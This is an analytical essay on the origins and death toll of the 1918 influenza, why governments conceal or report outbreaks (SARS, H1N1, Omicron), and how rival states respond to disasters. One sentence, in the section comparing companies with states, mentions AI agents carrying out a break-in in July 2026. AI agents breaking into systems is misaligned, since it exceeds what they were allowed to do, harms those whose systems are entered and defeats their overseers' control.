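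The best-known theory places the first cases in Haskell County, Kansas. Early in 1918 a country doctor there, Loring Miner, reported unusually dangerous influenza to the public health authorities. A few weeks later a large outbreak began at Camp Funston, an army camp a few hundred miles away, and the historian John Barry has argued that the two were connected. *The origins of the great pandemic* (Worobey, Cox and Gill, 2019) points out that Miner did not mention the discoloured faces seen in the pandemic. A more serious problem for the theory is that New York already had high influenza mortality in February, with the same unusual toll among young adults. The virus could still have come from the United States, but the outbreak at Camp Funston was not the first large one.

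The British army's base at Étaples, in northern France, had a suspicious outbreak more than a year earlier. In the winter of 1916–17 doctors there noticed a fast and often fatal "purulent bronchitis" that turned patients' faces blue. They found it in 45% of 156 consecutive autopsies. Army doctors at Aldershot, in southern England, described the same illness and thought it killed about half of those who caught it. Étaples was also a plausible place for the pandemic to start. *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* describes a crowded camp beside marshes full of migratory birds, with pigs, ducks and geese kept nearby for food. But Camp Funston also had plenty of pigs and poultry around it, according to *The influenza of 1918*.

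Gill and Oxford (2026), in *The 'Spanish' influenza pandemic*, used army records to check whether the disease had spread beyond Étaples. At Rouen, a hundred miles away, they identified 154 soldiers who died of known causes, mostly unrelated to wounds, between October 1916 and May 1917. Respiratory disease that might have been taken for purulent bronchitis killed 63 of them, and the deaths came in two distinct peaks, as in an epidemic.

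If this was the 1918 virus, it is odd that it spread so slowly. The hospitals held thousands of vulnerable patients but had no more than about one death a day, and historians know of no outbreak among French civilians nearby. Gill and Oxford answer that a bird virus new to humans may grow deep in the lungs, where it kills many of the people it infects but rarely passes to others until it mutates. H5N1 bird flu has behaved this way in Asia. A disease that spreads poorly is also hard to tell apart from bacterial infections in a cold, crowded camp. Gill and Oxford also propose that the virus could have reached New York with American medical volunteers in the "Harvard Unit", who served at Étaples on six-month contracts and, unlike British staff, could then go home. This is possible, but nobody has shown that a volunteer carried the virus.

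The case for China as the origin rests on reports of lung disease in the north of the country over several winters up to 1917–18. From February 1917, tens of thousands of Chinese labourers crossed Canada on their way to work for the Allies in France. But Worobey and colleagues cite evidence that influenza reached these labourers later than other groups in the same places. They also doubt that infected men could have crossed Canada without starting a noticeable outbreak. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* recounts an argument by some supporters of the theory that mortality was low in Canton because people there already had immunity. Poor records could also make mortality look low. *China and the global search for health security* describes a search of Peking University Library's databases that found only two articles on the pandemic's effects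 in China. According to one, the country was only mildly affected, while the other found that the disease had spread widely.

Genetic evidence weakly suggests that the virus began in North America. Researchers can compare a virus's genes with those of related viruses in birds and pigs to estimate when and where they came together. Worobey and colleagues report that most of the birdlike genes in the 1918 virus seem to come from the Western Hemisphere and probably combined in about 1915. The United States had an unusually severe influenza season that winter. Gill and Oxford, however, think the genes first mixed among wild birds in China. Douglas Gill helped write both papers, and the earlier one warns that early cases at Étaples would not prove that the virus began in Europe. It also describes a plan to test a few surviving tissue slides from Étaples for traces of the virus, which would be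 much better evidence than symptoms.

Even with proof that the first infection happened at Étaples, the state of origin would be in doubt. The camp was in France but under British control, and the International Law Commission's definition could cover either country.

### Where people died

Johnson and Mueller (2002) collected estimates from around the world in *Updating the Accounts* and put the death toll at about 50 million. The table shows their figures for the possible states of origin alongside those for India and Western Samoa. India's death rate is calculated from their figures because the paper misprints it as 6.1.

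| Place | Deaths | Per 1,000 people | Share of 50 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 675,000 | 6.5 | 1.4% |
| France | 240,000 | 7.3 | 0.5% |
| England and Wales | 200,000 | 5.8 | 0.4% |
| China | 4–9.5 million | 8–20 | 8–19% |
| India | 18.5 million | about 60 | 37% |
| Western Samoa | 8,500 | 236 | less than 0.1% |

If the virus came from the United States, less than 2% of the deaths occurred in the country of origin. If it came from China, at most about a fifth did, although China had a quarter of the world's people. India lost 27 times as many people as the United States, and nine times as many per head.

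Estimates of the worldwide death toll range from 17 million to 100 million, mainly because most countries had poor death records and the epidemic overwhelmed the people who kept them. Johnson and Mueller added up national estimates and got 49 million, then suggested that the true toll might be twice as high to allow for unrecorded deaths and unstudied places. The 100 million figure is therefore an upper limit, though people sometimes quote it as a count.

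Estimates of the death toll can depend on the method used, even for a country with fairly good records. Estimates from Japan's death registers range from 257,000 to 481,000 influenza deaths. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts instead and found about two million fewer people than expected.

Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018) give the lowest recent estimate, 17.4 million deaths, in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*. They compared deaths in 1918 and 1919 with those in nearby years in British India and 13 other countries, most of them European. After correcting for the war and longer trends, they applied the average rate of excess deaths to the whole world. They consider any total above 25 million unrealistic, because it would require many other countries to have suffered as badly as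 India.

The method seems to give India too little weight. Adding India raised the average for 1918 from 487 to 788 deaths per 100,000, as it would if India had a rate of about 4,700 and counted as one of 14 countries. But British India had 243 million people, and the other 13 countries had 159 million combined. At that rate, British India alone would have lost more than 11 million people, which leaves only 6 million deaths for everyone else. Using the Indian rate for British India and the other countries' average for the rest of the world gives about 21 million deaths, even on the generous assumption that Africans, Chinese and Indonesians died no more often than Europeans.

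India's toll is just as uncertain. Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, lists estimates that begin at 5 million, based on deaths registered in British-ruled districts by the end of November 1918. Later researchers compared successive censuses, which avoids relying on the registers but requires guessing how fast the population would otherwise have grown. Tumbe extended this method to the princely states, which the British ruled indirectly and most studies had left out, and found a population loss of 30 million. Some of that loss was births that never happened, so Tumbe puts the toll above 20 million, or about 6% of the population. Arnold (2019), in *Death and the Modern Empire*, thinks recent research supports 11 to 14 million, which is still more than the highest figure for China.

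### Does poverty explain India's losses?

Poverty explains part of the gap in death rates between countries. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray and colleagues, 2006) found that mortality varied more than thirtyfold among places with good death records, and that income per head accounted for much of the difference. Poor people were more likely to be badly fed or already ill, and less likely to have anyone to nurse them.

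But many poor places in India had relatively few deaths. By one estimate that Tumbe cites, influenza killed 7.2% of people in the Central Provinces and only 1.2% in Bengal. The monsoon had failed across much of the country in 1918, in the third-worst drought on record, but Bengal had normal rain. The price of rice fell by 12% in Bengal and rose by 25% in the Central Provinces. Elsewhere, too, the provinces with the steepest price rises tended to have the most deaths.

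Tumbe also compared 470 districts and found that populations grew more slowly between 1911 and 1921 where the drought was worse, fewer people could read, or more people belonged to the lowest castes. Population density made no clear difference. The evidence is indirect because population growth also depends on migration and births, and Tumbe had to use literacy figures from 1961 and caste figures from 2001, but it fits the pattern across provinces. Poverty made people vulnerable, and hunger probably made the epidemic far deadlier where the rains had failed.

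Influenza may not have caused all of India's extra deaths. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found that mortality was above normal in every month of 1918 and rose most among children under 15, unlike in the other countries they studied. They suspect famine or other diseases. Officials recorded most of the deaths as "fevers", a category that included malaria. The sharp peak in October and November is strong evidence that influenza caused most of the excess, but nobody can cleanly separate the deaths it caused from those caused by hunger.

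### Why it became "Spanish" flu

Governments at war had a military reason to hide the epidemic, because the enemy could have learned from reports of sickness how many soldiers were unfit to fight. According to *A year of terror and a century of reflection*, authorities barred many news agencies from covering it and allowed only stories that raised morale. Spain was neutral, so its newspapers reported freely, including when King Alfonso XIII fell ill in May 1918. Readers abroad concluded that the disease had started in Spain. About 257,000 Spaniards died, a death rate roughly twice that of England and Wales.

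Censorship may also have suppressed an early warning. The Étaples doctors published their findings in *The Lancet* in July 1917, but the title said only that the patients were at a base "in France". The censor did not allow the press to name Étaples until 1918. Gill and Oxford suspect that the doctors also avoided comparing death rates between hospitals, because that would have shown the army struggling with a disease it did not understand. There is no direct evidence for this, though the British official history of the war expresses regret that so few medical papers appeared.

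Secrecy also left civilians less prepared. American newspapers were under pressure to support the war. On 28 September 1918, Philadelphia officials held a parade to sell war bonds, although the disease was already in the city and doctors had warned against the event. About 200,000 people attended, and Philadelphia soon had one of the worst outbreaks in the country.

### The two Samoas

American Samoa and Western Samoa, neighbouring island territories in the South Pacific, had very different epidemics because their governments made opposite decisions. The United States ruled American Samoa, and New Zealand had occupied Western Samoa, a German colony, at the start of the war.

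On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* arrived at Apia, the main port of Western Samoa, from Auckland, where influenza was already spreading. Port officials let its sick passengers land. Within about two months, influenza had killed 22% of the population, according to *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region*, which puts the worldwide figure at about 3%.

The governor of American Samoa, John Poyer, quarantined arriving ships and kept boats from Western Samoa away. Nobody in American Samoa died of influenza during the pandemic's worst months. Poyer reportedly offered to send medical help to Western Samoa, but its military administrator, Robert Logan, reportedly refused. Help came from Australia in December and included a vaccine. *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918* (Shanks, 2018) explains that this vaccine was made from bacteria and contained no influenza virus.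 It may still have helped, perhaps against the bacterial infections that often followed influenza.

Samoans on both sides of the border lived in similar ways and had similarly little previous exposure to influenza, so the difference in deaths is much better evidence for quarantine than a comparison between Samoa and Europe would be. American Samoa did have the big advantage that few ships called there. Britain and South Africa dismissed quarantine as impractical, according to *Back to the Future*, and most countries that tried it acted too late. But Australia also kept out the deadly autumn wave for several weeks. According to *Public Health in a Federation*, it held ships for seven days if they had called at New Zealand or South African ports. Australia lost 2.7 people per 1,000, less than half the rate among New Zealanders of European descent, who in turn died at about a seventh of the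 Maori rate.

Quarantine mostly delayed the 1918 influenza. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* identifies only one area in the South Pacific, some remote islands in Fiji, that had no reported influenza by 1922. The delay was valuable because the virus had become less deadly by the time it arrived.

A New Zealand commission of inquiry in 1919 found neglect and poor judgement in the administration of Western Samoa. Anger over the deaths increased support for the Samoan independence movement in the 1920s. In June 2002 New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, formally apologised in Apia for letting the *Talune* land its passengers. New Zealand had been a bystander state when the pandemic began, but it governed the islands and sent them the ship, so Samoans could hold it responsible without knowing where the virus came from.

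### Did influenza help the Allies win?

Erich Ludendorff, who directed Germany's offensives in 1918, later complained that influenza had weakened the troops. The political scientist Andrew Price-Smith argued in 2009 that the disease hit Germany and Austria-Hungary earlier and harder than their enemies and may have tipped the balance of the war. Germany was certainly less able than the Allies to spare sick men, because its reserves were running out while American soldiers were arriving in large numbers.

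But the Allies were ill at the same time. *A Report on the Influenza Epidemic in the British Armies in France* (1919) records more than 36,000 influenza admissions in the British First Army alone between 18 May and 2 July 1918. Johnson and Mueller's figures also do not show that civilians in the Central Powers suffered more. Germany lost about 4 people per 1,000 and Austria 3, compared with 7 in France and 11 in Italy, though Hungary lost 13. The German figures are especially doubtful because the same table lists more deaths for Prussia than for all of Germany, which included Prussia.

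Timing is the best reason to doubt that influenza decided the war. The spring wave sickened many soldiers but killed few, and most returned to duty. The Allies broke the German line at Amiens on 8 August, and Ludendorff demanded an armistice by the end of September, before the deadliest weeks of the autumn wave. Athukorala (2020) points out in *The Great Influenza Pandemic of 1918–20* that in the Western countries at war, far more people died in the fighting than of influenza. The disease may have weakened the last German offensives, but neither side gained a lasting advantage from it.

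### Blame and cooperation after 1918

People blamed whichever country they already distrusted. Some Spaniards called it the French flu, Poles called it the Bolshevik disease, and an American official suggested that German agents had come ashore from submarines to spread it. *Is It the Chinese Plague?* (January 1919), a short item in a medical journal, reported the theory of James Joseph King, a US Army doctor. King thought that influenza was the pneumonic plague that had struck northern China in 1910, and that Chinese labourers had carried it to the trenches. In his account, the Germans caught it from labourers they captured. Influenza was not plague, and later evidence suggests that the labourers caught it after the people around them did.

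Governments did not know where the 1918 influenza had come from or even what caused it, so none could make a serious claim for compensation. The peace treaties made Germany pay for damage from the war but did not mention influenza. Governments therefore avoided the kind of dispute that later followed COVID-19, but no state came under pressure to explain what it had known or to change how it reported outbreaks.

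International health cooperation grew after the war, but mainly in response to other diseases. A typhus epidemic in Russia and Poland frightened governments farther west, and in 1920 the new League of Nations set up a commission to fight it. The commission became a permanent health organisation that collected and published outbreak reports from around the world. Doctors knew that lice spread typhus and officials knew which borders to watch, but for influenza they had no proven cause and no place to contain it.

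In 1926 governments revised the treaty that required them to notify one another of dangerous diseases. They added typhus and smallpox to its list of cholera, plague and yellow fever, but left out influenza, which had killed more people than any of these in 1918. An international network of influenza laboratories began work only after the Second World War, and governments did not agree until 2005 to report to WHO every case of human influenza caused by a new subtype.

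## Why do originating states hide or report a disaster?

Governments censored news of influenza in 1918 because it could have helped the enemy. In peacetime, the main reason to hide a disaster is usually to avoid the losses that disclosure brings, known as the reporting penalty. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the loss of food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in illness and lost work.

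Peru had more than 300,000 cases that year and could not have hidden them. A government with only a few dozen patients has more choice about whether to report them, and it can see what happened to Peru.

### A model of the decision

Malani, a law professor, and Laxminarayan, an economist, model the decision to report an outbreak as a game with three players: the country where the disease appears, its trading partners and WHO. The country first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks. If it finds a small local one, it can report it or keep quiet. A report brings medical help from WHO, which makes a full epidemic less likely, but also sanctions from trading partners, which reduce the spread of the disease abroad. In the basic version of the model, a country that keeps quiet receives neither help nor sanctions.

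The country reports if the sanctions would cost it no more than the losses at home that the help would prevent:

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

S is the harm sanctions would do to the country, and y is the harm an epidemic would do there, measured in the same units. The chance of an epidemic is p(0) without help and p(c) with it. Suppose help reduces that chance from 50% to 20%, and an epidemic would do 100 units of harm. Help then prevents 30 units of expected harm, so the country reports the outbreak if sanctions would do 30 or less. If an epidemic would do only 10 units of harm, help prevents just 3, and the country hides the outbreak to avoid even mild sanctions.

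In the model, a country gives no weight to deaths abroad, so it is most tempted to hide a disaster that would mainly hurt people in other countries. But greater harm at home does not guarantee that it will report the disaster, because the model assumes that a disease that kills more people at home also kills more abroad, and trading partners impose heavier sanctions for a deadlier disease.

Promises cannot solve the problem in this model, because once a country has reported an outbreak, its trading partners do best by restricting trade, whatever they said beforehand. They also ignore the reporting country's half of the lost trade, so they restrict trade more than would be best for everyone. Paying for better surveillance does not change whether a government reports, because the government makes that decision after finding the outbreak.

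*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) presents a later version of the model, in which evidence of an outbreak is private and imperfect. In this version, sanctions against a country that other states merely suspect of having an outbreak can encourage it to report, because it has less trade left to lose. Better tests can discourage reporting, because a reliable positive result gives trading partners a stronger reason to cut off trade. Rumours and other informal reports are less likely to discourage it.

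The basic model leaves out the chance that other countries find out anyway. A simpler rule, which is only illustrative, includes it. A state reports when

B + q(T + R) > T

A state that reports a disaster gains outside help worth B but loses T from disclosure. A state that hides the disaster loses nothing if it succeeds, but if others find out, which happens with probability q, it loses T plus an extra penalty R for the cover-up. Reporting is therefore better for the state when B + q(T + R) > T. With B = 2, T = 10 and R = 5, the left side is 6.5 at q = 0.3, so the state hides the disaster, and 11 at q = 0.6, so it reports.

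With these numbers, the state reports the disaster if the chance of discovery is above 53%. Doubling either the outside help or the penalty for a cover-up lowers that threshold to 40%, and halving the losses from disclosure lowers it to 30%. The figures are invented, but they show why reducing the losses of states that report a disaster could be more effective than increasing the penalty for hiding one.

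### Do governments respond to the penalty?

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused enforcement on travellers from countries with known meningitis, so a government that reported cases could expose its own pilgrims to stricter checks. The incentive reversed in 1996, when a new international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic.

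Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, followed 54 African countries through both changes. Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries that reported any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once reporting began to bring countries vaccine, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Compared with measles, which neither policy covered, the fall is smaller and statistically weaker, but the rise is just as clear.

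Most of the countries that stopped reporting had little meningitis to begin with. A country with a long history of epidemics could not plausibly claim to have no cases. WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis when the vaccine scheme began, which probably explains part of the later rise. But the new method should have made the most difference in the countries with the most disease, and reporting rose more in countries with less.

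For *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop recorded how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as from poor surveillance, so better laboratories alone would not end the delays.

Worsnop has also studied why governments impose the trade and travel restrictions that make reporting so damaging. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO advised against such restrictions because they would not stop the virus, but 47 of its 193 members imposed them anyway. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, Worsnop (2016) compared all 193 members and found that democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose restrictions, and to impose them quickly. These governments depend on voters but cannot treat many patients, so restrictions help protect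 them from blame. The result held after Worsnop accounted for trade ties and vulnerability to the disease. Most of the restrictions also affected the United States, which few governments wanted to offend, so the domestic pressure to impose them must have been strong.

About a quarter of states also went against WHO's advice during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that WHO's declaration of an emergency can provoke restrictions because it adds no penalty for the states that impose them. Kamradt-Scott and Rushton (2012), in *The revised International Health Regulations*, are more optimistic. Because three quarters of states followed WHO's advice in 2009, they think most had accepted a norm against excessive barriers. But for a government deciding whether to report, the number of states that restrict trade matters less than how much it trades with them.

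Worsnop has since described many of the border restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic as "security theatre", in *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre*. That description fits bans imposed after the virus has arrived, but some barriers work, as American Samoa's did in 1918. Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022), in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern*, accept that travel restrictions slowed the arrival of COVID-19 in some places. Governments will not give up a measure that sometimes saves their own citizens, so part of the penalty for reporting will probably remain. Compensating countries that report may be more realistic than asking others never to close their borders.

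### SARS: concealment, then a reversal

SARS is a much clearer example than COVID-19 of a disaster that hit its state of origin hardest. It appeared in southern China in November 2002. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Mainland China had 66% of the cases and 45% of the deaths. With Hong Kong, a Chinese territory that runs its own health system, the shares rise to 87% and 84%. Canada had 43 deaths, more than any other foreign country.

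The ranking per head is different. Singapore lost about 8 people per million and Canada 1.4, compared with 0.5 in China including Hong Kong. The mainland's figures may also be too low, because only 7% of its recorded patients died, compared with 17% in Hong Kong and Canada.

COVID-19 also had a very high origin share at first, but it then spread across the world. The origin share of SARS stayed high because health workers contained the outbreak. SARS patients rarely infected others before they had symptoms, so hospitals could stop the disease by isolating them.

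China's government at first shared little information about the SARS outbreak. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), Chinese law treated any infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. The ministry knew about the outbreak in January 2003. On 11 February, after text messages about a "deadly flu" had spread through the city of Guangzhou, officials in Guangdong province announced 305 cases. The ministry reported the outbreak to WHO the same day, about three months after the first patient fell ill, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. Twelve days later, the province's propaganda office stopped local media from reporting on the outbreak.

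In late February an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam. The national parliament met in Beijing in March to complete a change of leadership, and the authorities shared little with WHO until early April. After WHO's experts arrived in China, the authorities kept them out of Guangdong for eight days.

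In early April the health minister said that Beijing had only 12 SARS cases and three deaths. According to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to journalists that one military hospital in the city was treating 60 patients and that seven had died. *Time* magazine published the story. Fewsmith, writing in a journal on Chinese politics, reports that the Communist Party's top leaders warned officials on 17 April not to delay reports or cover anything up. Three days later the party removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The government began to publish daily figures and quarantined thousands of people. It had largely controlled the disease by late June.

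The rule explains the reversal fairly well. In January, discovery seemed unlikely to officials who controlled the press, and disclosure threatened both growth and political stability at a delicate moment. By April, foreign hospitals were treating patients, Jiang had exposed the false figures, and WHO had advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong. China was losing much of its trade and tourism anyway, so it had less to lose by reporting honestly. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak. This resembles Malani and Laxminarayan's result about sanctions based on suspicion.

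But the rule leaves out one of Beijing's strongest reasons to change course. Even without foreign help, China's leaders needed accurate figures to fight the disease, and they could not get them while they were telling officials to keep quiet.

### What the 2005 regulations changed

China broke no international rule by reporting SARS late, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The regulations grew out of discussions, dating back to a conference on cholera in 1851, about how to control disease without stopping trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the resulting principles, under which states report outbreaks early and other states limit their restrictions in return. Neither side kept to this bargain. WHO began to revise the regulations in 1995 after cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola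 in Zaire, according to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*. SARS gave governments a reason to finish the revision, and they adopted the new version in 2005.

The revised regulations cover any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event. WHO may also use news stories, laboratory reports and other unofficial sources, and the state must respond within 24 hours when WHO asks about them. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

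These changes mainly made a hidden outbreak more likely to be discovered. SARS had shown how much could be learned from unofficial sources. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, credits phone messages and ProMED-mail, an email service on which doctors share news of outbreaks, with first prompting WHO to question China.

The regulations were also meant to reduce the losses from disclosure. WHO can recommend how other states should respond, and their restrictions must not be tighter than "reasonably available alternatives" that would give the same protection. A state that goes much further than WHO advises must explain its scientific reasons. But WHO's recommendations are not binding, and it can do little more than publicly criticise states that ignore them. The regulations provide no compensation for lost trade, and a state that reports late faces no penalty except embarrassment.

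Reporting did become faster. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the dates of ProMED-mail and WHO reports between 2003 and 2009, and found that the gap narrowed as states adopted the new regulations. The gap was also smaller in countries with more civil liberties and higher human development. The researchers warn that a sharp drop in 2003 may distort the result, and internet access was spreading at the same time. The 24-hour deadline starts only once a government has assessed the event, so a reluctant government can delay reporting by assessing it slowly.

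### Mexico and South Africa

Mexico was the first country to report a pandemic under the new rules. In April 2009 it sent samples from patients with an unusual pneumonia to a laboratory in Canada, which identified a new H1N1 influenza virus. The government announced the outbreak, closed schools and told people to stay apart. According to the Stimson Center's *The Revised International Health Regulations*, these measures and swift international notification probably slowed the spread beyond the Americas.

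Several Asian countries banned Mexican pork, and large German and Japanese tour operators cancelled all their trips to Mexico, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico tourism braces for swine flu slowdown*. People could not catch swine flu by eating pork, but *AH1N1 impact on the Mexican pork meat market* (Ayala, 2017) estimates that the fear that they could cost Mexico's economy $94 million. Worsnop cites a loss of $2.3 billion in trade that spring. Foreign visitors spent about $2 billion less in 2009 than in 2008, according to The Independent's *2009 swine flu, financial crisis hurt Mexico tourism*, though the financial crisis caused part of that fall.

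Even so, reporting the outbreak probably did Mexico less harm than hiding it would have. American scientists had already found the same virus in two children in California, so Mexico could have kept the outbreak secret for at most another week or two. It also needed foreign laboratories to find out what was killing its patients.

South Africa had less to gain from reporting. On 24 November 2021 its scientists reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Britain suspended flights the next day, and by 13 December 90 countries had imposed travel bans, according to the airline association IATA's *Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease*. Ticket sales for travel to, from and within South Africa fell from about 45% of their pre-pandemic level to 7%. More than 600 tourism businesses lost over $63 million in cancelled bookings within days, according to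 a survey cited in Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules*.

South Africa may not have been the state of origin, because nobody knows where Omicron emerged. Other countries soon found cases with no recent link to southern Africa, but most of them did not face similar bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained in *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021) that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to *Omicron*, a review of the episode.

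The rule can explain South Africa's report, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also sequenced the variant and the news would have come out within days. But the government probably didn't reach its decision that way, because South African scientists routinely sequenced samples and shared the results, which left it little opportunity to weigh the consequences of reporting first. Critics feared that the travel bans would teach other countries to stay silent. South African scientists still reported two more Omicron subvariants the following April, but it is unknown whether the bans taught less open governments to stay silent.

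### Local officials, companies and national leaders

Several Chinese authorities hid information about SARS, including from one another. In January 2003 experts sent Guangdong's health bureau a "top secret" report on the disease, and for three days nobody authorised to open it was available. Because the report was secret, the bureau could not discuss it with other provinces or warn Hong Kong. Beijing's city government later hid the extent of its epidemic from the party leadership, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April, after a false briefing from the ministry, the premier chaired a meeting that declared SARS under "effective control".

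Local officials face a similar calculation. They risk their careers if they report bad news, and their superiors are the ones who might discover a cover-up. After the reversal in April, China made officials sign pledges that held them responsible for SARS cases in their areas. The Institute of Medicine account warns that this could encourage lying, because an official could lose a job for having an outbreak as well as for hiding it. In the earlier example, adding 5 to both the loss from disclosure and the penalty for a cover-up lowers the threshold for reporting only from 53% to 52%, while adding 5 to the penalty alone lowers it to 40%.

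Local agencies can also exaggerate. *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* (Saak and Hennessy, 2016) points out that local authorities may have a strategic reason to ask for help when higher authorities have to ration it.

National leaders can correct false reports from below, as Beijing did when it sent inspectors to 26 provinces. They can also hide the disaster themselves, as the Soviet leadership did in 1986 and China's national health commission did in January 2020. Inspectors from the capital don't help in such cases, so the information has to come from foreign detectors, leaks or independent scientists.

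A company's incentives resemble those of a state that reports an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan compare the state's trading partners to consumers who learn of a defect and can only refuse to buy. But a company that gives a warning rarely gets help comparable to free vaccine, and it may face lawsuits as well as lost sales. At Bhopal, plant staff told the police that everything was fine while gas was escaping. OpenAI also had to decide what to disclose after its agents' break-in of July 2026. A government can punish companies for concealment with fines and prosecutions, which no international body can do to a government. Even so, a government may have nothing to report until the company discloses what happened.

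### Does heavy harm at home make a state more open?

A state that suffers heavy harm at home has more reason to seek help and a harder time hiding the disaster. The meningitis data support this, since the countries with the most disease kept reporting. Peru was unable to hide its cholera, as was Beijing its SARS patients by April 2003.

But a disaster harms rulers differently from the population. If it kills many citizens, it may show that the government ignored warnings or built something dangerous, so its leaders have more to lose from the truth. The Soviet government was in that position after Chernobyl in 1986. Despite heavy harm at home, it was slow to issue warnings and unwilling to accept official American help. Help is also worth less when most of the damage is already done. Foreign teams could not recover the fallout the reactor had released, whereas a vaccine can still stop an epidemic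 that is under way.

Timing explains much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. A warning would do the most good at the start of an epidemic, but few people are ill then and officials can hope the problem will disappear. As more people die, concealment becomes harder and less useful. Heavy harm at home therefore tends to make a state more open eventually, often after the disease has crossed the border. A nuclear or industrial accident can do much of its damage before the pressure to disclose it builds.

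Whether people can talk about the harm also matters. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter delays in reporting outbreaks to wider internet access and a freer press. Countries with these advantages also tend to be richer and have better laboratories, so the link does not prove that internet access or a free press shortened the delays. The data also omit outbreaks that governments hid successfully, so nobody knows how often concealment works.

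## When do bystander states help, exploit or make new rules?

Once other governments learn of a disaster, they can send help, stand aside, use the disaster against the state of origin, or press for rules to prevent a repeat. Within five months of Chernobyl, Western governments had between them offered help, banned food imports and agreed on two treaties with Moscow.

Most research on this question concerns earthquakes, storms and droughts. Their damage mostly stays where it happens, so a foreign government that sends help is rarely protecting its own people. But these disasters still show how rivals behave when one of them is suddenly weak.

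### Does disaster bring rivals together?

Since 2000, Ilan Kelman and other researchers have studied "disaster diplomacy", or how disasters and preparations for them affect conflict and cooperation. On the website Disaster Diplomacy, Kelman concludes that a disaster can speed up diplomacy for weeks or months, but only if the two sides already had some other basis for it, such as trade links or secret negotiations. Over years, a new leader or an old grievance matters more than the disaster. Sometimes a disaster makes relations worse.

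The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 hit two countries with civil wars, so the outcomes can be compared. In Aceh, Indonesia, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement the following August, and it has lasted. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarrelled over aid, voters elected a hard-line president, and the war continued until the army won it in 2009. As Kelman explains in E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, the Aceh talks had begun two days before the tsunami. In Sri Lanka, some leaders drew personal power from the war, and neither side trusted the other.

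Greece and Turkey, the usual example of a disaster bringing states together, had already begun to improve relations when earthquakes struck them three weeks apart in 1999. The earthquakes prompted widespread public sympathy in both countries, but popular enthusiasm nearly upset the governments' cautious plans. Other governments have refused help from rivals. Cuba turned down American aid during a drought in 1998, and the United States turned down offers from Cuba, Venezuela and Iran after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

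Kelman knows of no case in which a disaster alone started a new diplomatic process. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because most pairs of governments have had some earlier contact that a researcher can find once relations improve. The comparison between Aceh and Sri Lanka is better evidence, since the same tsunami hit both places and only one had talks under way.

Statistical studies suggest that rivals seldom attack a country that has just suffered a disaster. Travis Nelson examined disasters that killed at least 10,000 people and found no case since 1950 in which an opponent then started a conflict with the affected country, according to a summary of the study, *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010). But affected countries sometimes started conflicts themselves, mostly after a badly managed recovery and unrest at home.

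Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, found a similar danger in data from 1900 to 2010. When sudden disasters struck pairs of rival states, their next militarised dispute, which could involve threats or shows of force as well as fighting, came sooner. The effect was strongest where the states had serious internal strife and several rivals. The researchers think that leaders who have handled a disaster badly pick a quarrel abroad to distract voters and critics.

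The wider research is divided. *Contention, Cooperation, and Context* (Canavan and Ide, 2024) reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2022 and found that 55% linked disasters to a higher risk of political conflict and 23% to a lower one. These percentages count studies without weighing their quality, and almost all the research covers Africa and Asia. *De-escalation and Diplomacy* (Ide, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to cases in the Indo-Pacific where disasters temporarily lowered the risk.

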